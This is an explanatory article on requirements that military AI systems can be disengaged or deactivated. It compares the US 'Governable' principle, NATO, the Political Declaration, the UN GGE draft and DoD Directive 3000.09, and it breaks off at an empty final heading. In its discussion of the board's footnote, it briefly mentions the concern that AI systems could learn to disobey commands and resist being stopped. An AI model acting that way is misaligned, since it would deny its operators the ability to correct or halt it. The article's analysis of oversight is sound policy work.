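# Disengagement and deactivation requirements in military AI principles

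## What the principles ask for, and the terms they use

Governments and military alliances have published principles for how their armed forces build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A recurring promise is that the forces can stop a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US Department of Defense made this promise on 21 February 2020 in "Governable", the last of its five ethical principles. According to the Department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, it will design and engineer its AI capabilities so that they do what they are meant to do and can notice and avoid "unintended consequences". The same capabilities must also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

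The principle covers both combat and non-combat uses. In a memorandum, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed it word for word and applied it to AI capabilities "of any scale", for warfighting and for business, so it covers a program that orders spare parts as well as an armed drone. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration on military AI contain similar commitments in somewhat different words. The Department now keeps its 2020 announcement in an archive of historical material, with a warning that some of it may be outdated. That label does not by itself repeal or confirm the principle.

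### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2020

The principle began with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advises the Secretary of Defense. The board spent 15 months on the subject and voted at a public meeting on 31 October 2019. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the board's draft already asked for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems, but that some members thought it left too much to chance.

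Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, argued that AI systems can behave in ways their designers find very hard to predict, and that the principles should explicitly require that a human can reliably deactivate every one of them (Defense Daily, 2019). Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman and a former chief executive of Google, proposed a compromise under which either a human or an automatic system could deactivate them. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", that technical difficulties made them harder (Hillis and four other members had dialled in), and that the principles then passed with all in favour.

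Press reports of the amendment differ. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* gives the wording as "human disengagement" alone. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, Hillis wants a switch that works either automatically or by hand. The Defense Innovation Board's published text, *AI Principles*, has "human or automated". The table compares this text with the draft, as Klare reports it, and with the version the Department adopted four months later.

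| | Board's draft | Board's final text, October 2019 | Department's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system must detect and avoid | unintended harm and disruption | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what does the stopping | no mention | "human or automated" | no mention |
| Conduct that calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

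Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was to coordinate work on the principles. He attributed most of the differences between the board's language and the Department's to lawyers, who he said had wanted wording appropriate to the Department, and he said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations. He was speaking of all five principles together, and his example of where the Department had gone further than the board came from a different principle, the one on traceability. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports no explanation from him for the removal of "human or automated".

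The loss changed the strict obligation less than it may seem. The board's "or" already allowed a purely automatic stop, so its text never guaranteed a human off switch. But the Department did remove the explicit notice to designers that they had to provide for either a human or an automatic stop. On this point, it returned to the position of the draft that some board members had found too loose.

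The removal of the word "escalatory" is a similar case. Unintended behaviour includes unintended escalation, so the scope of the duty stayed the same, but the text no longer mentions the danger the board had in mind. The board's supporting document describes a possible "flash war", in which AI systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than political leaders can find a way to back down. It suggests borrowing an idea from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices hit a preset threshold. Military equivalents might cap the amount of force a system may use, or separate AI cyber systems from one another. The change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" has drawn less comment, but it widens the duty because unintended consequences can be harmless.

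The adopted sentence doesn't mention a human operator or monitor, but several readers have taken it to require one. The Washington Times (2020) described a policy under which a human monitor can override the technology at all times. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, wrote that human operators must possess the ability to disengage or deactivate. Read literally, the sentence assigns that ability to the AI capabilities themselves, so a system that switches itself off would comply. In explaining the requirement, Shanahan said only that "there has to be a way" to do it, PBS reported.

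Neither version requires that a system be capable of complete shut-off. The Defense Innovation Board considered such a rule but decided against it because, as a footnote explains, the armed forces may already use non-AI weapons that they cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter requirement for AI could constrain the Department. An artillery shell in flight is one example of such a weapon. In the same footnote, the Board also grants that concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable", so the principle is a compromise between the two concerns.

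### Disengaging, deactivating and kinds of weapon

Neither text defines "disengage" or "deactivate", although the difference affects what engineers have to build. On the plainest reading, to disengage is to break off a task or an attack while the system stays switched on. For example, a missile disengages if it receives an abort command, turns away from its target and comes down in empty sea. Its engine, guidance and radio all have to keep working for it to do this. To deactivate is to switch off a system or one of its functions. When the crew of an anti-aircraft gun put it on standby, the radar may keep turning, but the gun cannot fire until someone switches the firing function back on.

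Deactivation would be a poor remedy for a missile in flight, because a missile that loses power falls wherever it happens to be. Disengagement would do little to help with a gun whose software misreads every aircraft, because after breaking off one engagement the gun will soon start another.

Weapons also differ in how much an operator can intervene. The usual terms come from DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Defense Innovation Board puts the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radars, in this class. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the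 targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, as with a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.

These classes concern autonomy, which is separate from AI. The board notes that Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two anti-radar drones that the US Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, would count as autonomous weapons under the directive, although they contained no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, an unarmed vessel for finding submarines, can carry AI but is not a weapon. So the governable principle would apply to AI on the Sea Hunter but not to Pave Tiger, while the directive's rules for autonomous weapons would apply only to Pave Tiger. Depending on the system, a developer may have to satisfy the principle, the rules, both or neither.

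### The five steps of a stop

In an invented example, an air-defence gun guards an airfield while an operator watches its screen. A friendly transport aircraft approaches with a broken transponder, the device that identifies it. The gun's software classes the aircraft as hostile and begins to track it. Five things must now happen to stop the gun.

1. Detecting the problem. The operator has to notice that the track is wrong, perhaps because the flight schedule shows a transport due at that minute, or a separate device has to flag it. The software that made the error will probably display an ordinary engagement.
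2. Deciding to stop. The operator has to conclude that the gun is mistaken and the schedule right, and has to have the authority to act on that conclusion.
3. Getting the command to the system. The order travels from the console to the gun, over a cable or a radio link that may be damaged or jammed.
4. The system obeying. The gun has to accept the command and drop the target, even if it has already begun its firing sequence.
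5. Reaching a safe state. The gun ends up unable to fire at the transport and does not pick it up again a moment later, and the people on the airfield know that they have lost some of their protection.

A failure at any of the five steps in this sequence can bring the transport aircraft down. The operator may be looking at another screen, or may see the error and trust the machine anyway. The radio link may drop the command. The gun may finish its burst before it responds, or it may stop, restart, and target the same aircraft again.

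Since every step has to succeed, their chances multiply:

P(stop) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the whole stop works about 77 per cent of the time. Raising every step to 99 per cent brings the total to about 95. The times, meanwhile, add up, and their sum has to be shorter than the time left before the gun fires. An operator who takes three seconds to notice the error and four to decide is too late if the gun fires after six, however good the switch. (All these figures are illustrative; real ones would depend on the weapon and the crew.)

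A shutdown button covers only part of this. It sends the command to the gun, and if it cuts the power directly, it may also force the gun to stop. It can't detect a problem or decide whether to shut the gun down. Cutting the power also doesn't guarantee a safe result, as the missile example shows.

Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, described a broader mechanism to Federal News Network and other reporters. Hardware or a dedicated processor would supervise the software and prevent it from ever taking a particular forbidden action. Such a device can detect, decide and enforce without waiting for a person. But someone must identify the forbidden action beforehand, and Hillis's complaint was that AI systems do things their designers did not foresee.

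The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document went into more engineering detail. In it, the Board asked for catalogues of the ways each system might fail, systems that can detect when they have moved outside their intended domain of use, and architectures that permit safe interruption or isolation. The Board thought that in some cases the system should halt, and in others it should "reach back" to a human operator for guidance. Little of this detail survives in the adopted principle, which mentions detection and then disengagement or deactivation. The principle does not cover the decision to stop, the communications link, or the condition in which the stop leaves the system. It mentions detecting only unintended consequences, although unintended behaviour is supposed to trigger the stop. Somebody or something must therefore also recognise that behaviour, a requirement the principle leaves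 unstated.

### What the principle leaves open

Even the people who wrote the principle did not settle whether a person or the machine should do the deactivating. Michael McQuade, the Carnegie Mellon University vice president who led the board's discussion of the principle, told reporters that this was "probably not as relevant" as the general rule that deactivation had to happen, according to Defense Daily. Schmidt's amendment allowed an automatic stop, but he still spoke of human control as a line that "should not be crossed". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* interpreted the board's debate as being about whether weapons would have to be slow enough for humans to interrupt, which in many cases would defeat their purpose. Klare reports that the Arms Control Association had urged the board to require automatic deactivation whenever an autonomous system loses contact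 with its operators. Neither the board's text nor the Department's contains that rule.

The principle also sets no time limit, so a stop that takes effect after the gun has fired is still literally an ability to deactivate. Nor does it specify how often the stop has to work. Hillis had explicitly asked for reliability, but neither version of the governable principle uses the word. Another of the five principles, headed "Reliable", provides for testing and assurance, but only within a capability's "explicit, well-defined uses". The need for a stop is probably greatest when a system has gone outside those uses, so a programme could test everything the "Reliable" principle covers and still learn little about whether the stop works.

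In 2020, the Department had not settled who would check compliance with the principles. Officials said it would not field capabilities that failed to meet them. But Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) also quotes Shanahan as "not suggesting enforcement at the beginning". He had in mind "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to comply. The officials declined to name who was in charge of implementation. The 2021 memorandum gave the JAIC the coordinating role and required a plan within 150 days, with metrics "as applicable".

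Shanahan defended the breadth of the principles, arguing that specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS that she worried about "ethics-washing" and noted that the word "appropriate", used in the principle on responsibility, is open to interpretation. "Unintended" is at least as hard to interpret, since people can disagree about what a commander or a designer intended.

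In March 2020 the JAIC issued its first request for proposals that listed the principles as applicable standards. It asked bidders to document how their products had dealt with the issues the principles raise. The JAIC wrote in *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* that it had not yet defined the criteria for judging the answers. If a bidder had described a shutdown button, the evaluators would have had no agreed way to decide whether that was enough.

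## How the national and international texts differ

In its 2020 principle, the Pentagon promised the ability to stop a system. The NATO text and the Political Declaration on military AI share much of that principle's wording, but they treat stopping a system as one way to respond when it behaves in unintended ways. A UN expert group has also drafted a deactivation clause, which applies only to autonomous weapons.

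NATO lists "Governability" as the fifth of six principles in its 2021 AI strategy. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a two-page statement that the United States developed and other states may endorse. The UN deactivation clause comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Diplomats there spent two and a half years on a draft that the chair kept revising, and the *Rolling text* (2025) has the clause as it stood on 18 December 2025.

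| Text | Date | What it provides on stopping | Required or an example | Who must be able to stop the system | Legal force | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Governable" principle | February 2020 | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Required | Not stated | Department policy | None in the principle; a 2021 memorandum required an internal plan |
| NATO governability principle | 2021 | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" | An ability to respond is required; stopping is an example | Not stated, but the principle includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Political commitment | None in the principle |
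| Political Declaration | 2023 | Safeguards such as an ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating | An example | Not stated | Not binding | Endorsing states undertake to release appropriate information on how they carry it out |
| GGE on LAWS draft | December 2025 | Weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms | One of a list of measures that states "should" take | Not stated; a device inside the weapon is enough | None, as a draft | Internal reporting of incidents that may violate the law of war |

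### Stopping as one response among several

The words "such as" in NATO's principle change what a developer has to prove. A programme with no means of stopping its system fails the American principle, but it could still meet NATO's if someone can take another effective step. Suppose image-recognition software on a patrol aircraft begins to label fishing boats as warships. The crew could leave it running and check every label by eye, or use it only over stretches of sea where it has worked well. If a gun is firing at the wrong aircraft, it is hard to think of an adequate response that doesn't stop the attack, so the two principles probably require much the same for weapons. The difference matters more for planning, logistics and intelligence software, where correcting the output is often better than shutting the system down.

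NATO's sentence is broader than the Pentagon's in two respects. It covers how forces use AI applications as well as how they develop them, so a commander who disabled a stop function in the field would be going against it. The Pentagon's sentence is about design and engineering. NATO also promises "appropriate human-machine interaction", which comes closer than anything in the American text to giving a person a role in stopping the system, although "appropriate" doesn't specify how large that role should be.

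NATO's revised 2024 strategy names the six principles, including governability, as commitments the allies had already endorsed. NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies all six to systems that use AI. NATO has also set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put them into practice.

The Political Declaration is looser. Endorsing states agree that they should have appropriate safeguards against failures, but the declaration gives the ability to respond to unintended behaviour only as an example of a safeguard, and disengaging or deactivating the system only as an example of a response. A state could therefore endorse the declaration, field a system that nobody can shut down, and cite its other safeguards as justification.

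The Declaration's measures are not legally binding, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains. The United States launched it in February 2023 at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November. Later that month the State Department counted 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The summit was part of a series known as REAIM, whose participants have agreed on separate general documents that are also voluntary.

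### National positions outside the United States

As NATO members, Britain and France share the alliance's governability principle, but Britain's own framework has no principle of that name. The Ministry of Defence's five principles of 2022, which its directive JSP 936 puts into practice, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The nearest equivalent to governability is responsibility, which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life but doesn't mention switching the system off.

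In a 2018 paper for the Geneva expert group, China listed the impossibility of termination among the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. By that definition, a weapon with a working off switch is not a lethal autonomous weapon, so a ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover it. Under the December 2025 draft, which has no such requirement, a weapon counts as one if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

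Transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record other governments' positions in the Geneva talks. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, so they are not official records, but the positions are clear enough. Australia and Japan broadly supported the draft that the chair circulated in the last week of talks, and France said it could live with it. India called the draft promising but wanted more discussion of its control measures, some of which it did not yet think armed forces could carry out. China said it still had concerns about particular paragraphs.

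### The deactivation clause in the Geneva draft

Unlike the American and NATO principles, the December 2025 clause applies even when an autonomous weapon behaves as its designers intended. Such a weapon should still have a way of being stopped, for instance if a ceasefire begins or civilians enter the area. The clause also adds the word "timely". It sets no specific time limit, but it rules out a stop that takes effect only after the weapon has fired, which the Pentagon's wording literally allows.

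The words "and/or" partly weaken the clause. A drone that destroys itself when a two-hour timer runs out would satisfy it even if nobody could recall the drone during those two hours. The draft accepts a timer in place of an operator who can respond to events, although a timer only limits how long a mistake can last.

The clause also covers fewer systems than the Pentagon's principle does. It excludes a program that orders spare parts, for example, because such a program is not a weapon. But the draft applies to weapons with or without AI, so it would cover the anti-radar drones that the US Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, which had no AI.

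Other measures on the same list would limit the damage if a stop failed. States should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. Suppose that a faulty weapon attacks wrong targets at an average rate of r per hour, that an operator needs S hours to stop it, and that its mission can last no longer than T hours. The expected number of wrong attacks is then at most

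r × min(S, T)

With two wrong attacks an hour and a stop that takes half an hour, the figure is one. Limiting the mission to 15 minutes halves it, even if the stop never works at all. A cap on the number of engagements puts a ceiling on the total whatever the other values are. (The figures are invented.)

Elsewhere, the draft lists understandable interfaces, instructions and training for personnel as steps to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. These help an operator notice or avoid mistakes, but none of them stops the weapon.

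### Whether the measures are compulsory

The verb "should" and the phrase "inter alia", Latin for "among other things", apply to the whole list of control measures. On a natural reading, a state could treat the measures as examples of good practice and choose among them. Delegations argued about this at the expert group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. Canada wanted the measures to depend on context and did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "inter alia" risked making essential safeguards optional.

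The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, took the strictest view. It argued that every measure on the list was necessary for autonomous weapons, even if the details would vary from case to case. It pointed out that the wording was already modest, since some measures required only that a user be able to do something, and none set a maximum area or operating time.

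Singapore raised a practical difficulty with a proposed phrase that would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. It said that air-defence systems face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring the ability to break off a single engagement, but a weaker one against requiring the ability to deactivate the system. A crew may have no time to stop an air-defence gun from firing at the first aircraft it misidentifies, but they can still put the gun on standby before it fires at a second.

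Delegations also disagreed about word order. The December draft had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair later changed to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the older phrase could lead readers to require continuous human control. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a broader set of controls, and it supported the change. The new order allows for an automatic stop, as did the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 wording, "human or automated".

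The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted a draft paragraph that would have committed states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" in it, because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion.

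The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The December deactivation clause is therefore good evidence of what states were prepared to discuss, but not of the wording they agreed on.

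Even the word "must" in the report is less binding than it appears. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that "must" reflects only obligations each state already has. It added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

### The limits the ICRC wants

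Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to limit the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapon use. It also calls for effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It has not set specific figures for the time or area limits.

The ICRC reasons from the weapon's effects. In Geneva it said that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does in a specific attack, but that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view an off switch is one of several means of control, and a short mission over an empty stretch of sea may make up for a weak off switch. But a time limit would not protect a hospital ship that entered the area in the first minute, which is presumably why the ICRC also asks for supervision.

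The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's control measures and its prohibition on using weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A second addition would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

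Both proposals deal with situations in which an operator would probably stop the weapon too late. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. A soldier can surrender in a second or two, and an operator watching several weapons could easily miss it. The proposal on objects restricts targets because some objects change status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military objective throughout, so an operator has less need to stop an attack on one.

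### The votes and the 2026 review conference

Support for treaty talks grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 39 parties to the convention and three observer states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (*Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). The group included France, Germany and Pakistan. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

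UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 also calls on the parties to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution in favour of negotiating rules in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Such resolutions put pressure on governments but don't oblige them to negotiate.

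The convention's seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Under the convention's consensus rule, however, any single state can block a decision, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (Other reports give the word as "elaborate".)

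The result is a two-year mandate for a group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

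### Voluntary principles or a treaty

Russia argued against new rules at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also expects such weapons to bring large advantages, including less of the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States also holds that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026.

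Turkey's objections were partly industrial. It did not want the report to restrict legitimate research and development or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. It also argued that discussions are most productive when they proceed by consensus and record where states agree. Hürriyet Daily News gives a less flattering explanation for the resistance, which is that countries that already have the technology don't want to be constrained.

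Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves too much unsettled. In den Bosch told Reuters that supporters see a need for new rules because the law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, which leaves gaps in accountability. Panama argued in Geneva that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operations lead to a war crime. Austria wanted legal clarity and feared that many different national approaches and interpretations would undermine the law.

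The texts give Austria's position some support. The Pentagon, NATO and the Declaration's endorsers use much of the same vocabulary but set out three different duties. The United States has signed up to all three. If a critic accused it of fielding a system without an off switch, the government's answer would depend on which text it chose to cite.

NATO members are also divided on this. France and Germany joined the 2025 call for negotiations, while the United States and Turkey oppose a binding treaty. All four share the same governability principle, under which armed forces should be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, but they disagree on whether the law should require it.

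A treaty might change less about the off switch than its supporters hope. If states made the December 2025 clause binding word for word, a weapon could still have a self-destruct timer instead of a way for an operator to stop it, and the clause would still not cover AI outside autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's voluntary principle is stricter on both points. The advantage of a treaty would be that no government could drop or reinterpret the duty on its own, as a defence ministry can with its own policy. But the draft provides only for internal investigation and reporting of incidents, so other states would have little way to check whether a weapon's stop worked.

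## What US weapons policy requires before a system is fielded

For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon checks internally whether operators can stop them. It does this under DoD Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which was first issued more than seven years before the AI principles. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It reprints the five principles and requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with them, so the governable principle applies to every AI-enabled weapon the directive covers. The directive also gives programme managers more specific duties, and requires them to get two rounds of approval from senior officials for some weapons.

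### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so it can apply to a weapon that jams radars. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as wire-guided missiles), or systems that are not weapons.

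Excluded systems that use AI still come under the governable principle, but the directive's reviews don't apply to them. For example, the directive doesn't require any senior official to verify beforehand that an AI cyber tool can be stopped if it spreads into a hospital's network. The same is true of software that recommends targets to a planning staff. That may change for planning software, because the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain" of software and sensors behind an attack as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,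 favours a more modest update of the definitions.

How far the directive covers early research is less obvious. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive calls it a myth that the directive regulates research, experiments and prototypes. The directive's scope includes design and testing, but the senior reviews start only at "formal development". For a major programme, that means Milestone B, the decision that opens full engineering work, and for others it comes after the preliminary design review. A laboratory can therefore fly a demonstrator without senior approval. That does not extend to a prototype sent to a war zone, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, whatever the acquisition route.

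### Ending an engagement and deactivating functions

Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, an operator might send a drone to destroy a mobile radar within 20 minutes, inside an area five kilometres across. If the radar leaves that area, the drone must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing.

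This is close to what the principle calls disengaging, and it can work even if nobody notices a problem, because the drone only has to compare its clock and position with its orders. But the duty does little to prevent mistakes within the time and area limits, such as attacking a milk lorry in the middle of the permitted area after five minutes.

The deactivation requirement applies to the system's interface, which must provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The interface must also show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator takes and which the system takes itself. The word "functions" allows a crew to switch off only part of a system. The paragraph sets no time limit, so a clear procedure could still be slow.

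The definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets a rough time standard: the operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. Of the five steps of a stop, these provisions help most with detecting the problem, deciding and obeying. The directive also requires cybersecurity and resistance to tampering, which may help protect the link, but it doesn't specify the state in which a stop should leave the weapon.

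The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The former official considers the belief that it does perhaps the most pernicious myth about the policy. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text doesn't support that. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise by choosing when and where to launch, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation.

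Military doctrine may be moving further from human approval of each attack. The Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A person who only monitors such a system can do little to control it other than stop it.

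### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt groups needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

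| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within them, or ends them or obtains operator input | No separate item |
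| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that programmers can correct it fast enough |
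| Deactivation | No separate item | Controls give trained operators clear procedures |
| Training | No separate item | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and crews use them |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Deactivation procedures become a separate item only at the second review, when changing the hardware is expensive. A manager who leaves them until then may find that the weapon cannot receive a deactivation command. Officials check that the design allows the weapon to end an engagement, but the list for the second review does not specifically require a demonstration that the finished weapon does so when it should. The general testing rules ought to cover this, and a careful manager would bring the test result to the second review anyway.

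The former official describes the reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules. Outsiders have little way to judge how strictly reviewers apply it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The Pentagon had since been "largely unforthcoming" about such reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

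Approval covers a particular weapon and use. If the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside that approval, the weapon needs both reviews again.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only objects;
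- operator-supervised weapons that engage only objects and defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some jammers do.

The airfield gun from the earlier example would probably fall in the second group and be exempt, provided that its operator can end an engagement in time. The senior officials would then not check whether the operator can do this. The Department would still have to document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding, and the ordinary acquisition and safety checks would have to establish that the operator can intervene.

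The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons only when they defended crewed bases and platforms. The 2023 version also exempts them when they defend uncrewed vehicles or are used in networked defence, in which the weapon may sit some distance from the base or ship it protects. An operator at the base then depends on the network to stop the weapon.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Under the 2023 text, any one of the four reviewing officials may request the waiver, whereas the 2012 text joined its three officials with "and", which suggests a joint request. The 2012 text also expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 text drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews. Congress has since legislated on notification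 of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

A waiver removes the senior review but leaves the design requirements in place. A weapon fielded urgently under a waiver still needs clear deactivation procedures, although no under secretary has to confirm that it has them.

### Correcting a weapon's behaviour by reprogramming

Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 directive requires tests before fielding to show that programmers can change the system with "sufficient rapidity to enable timely correction" of unintended behaviour that appears in later operations. It does not specify how many hours or days a correction may take.

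Faster reprogramming can make a commander more willing to switch a weapon off, though it can't stop one already on its way to the wrong target. Suppose that snow causes a drone's software to mistake ambulances for missile launchers. Breaking off an attack saves only one ambulance, while grounding the drones saves the rest but leaves the unit without them. If a correction takes two months, the commander has a much stronger reason to keep flying and hope that operators catch the errors than if it takes two days.

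New software can break something that used to work, including the stop function, so the directive requires further testing to ensure that changes have not degraded critical safety features. If the algorithms change enough, senior officials must also review the weapon again. Testing a patch can take much longer than writing it, and the directive includes no guidance on reconciling these checks with a "timely" correction. A programme should therefore probably measure the whole cycle, from the first report of a fault to tested software on the weapon.

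### A loitering munition that loses its link

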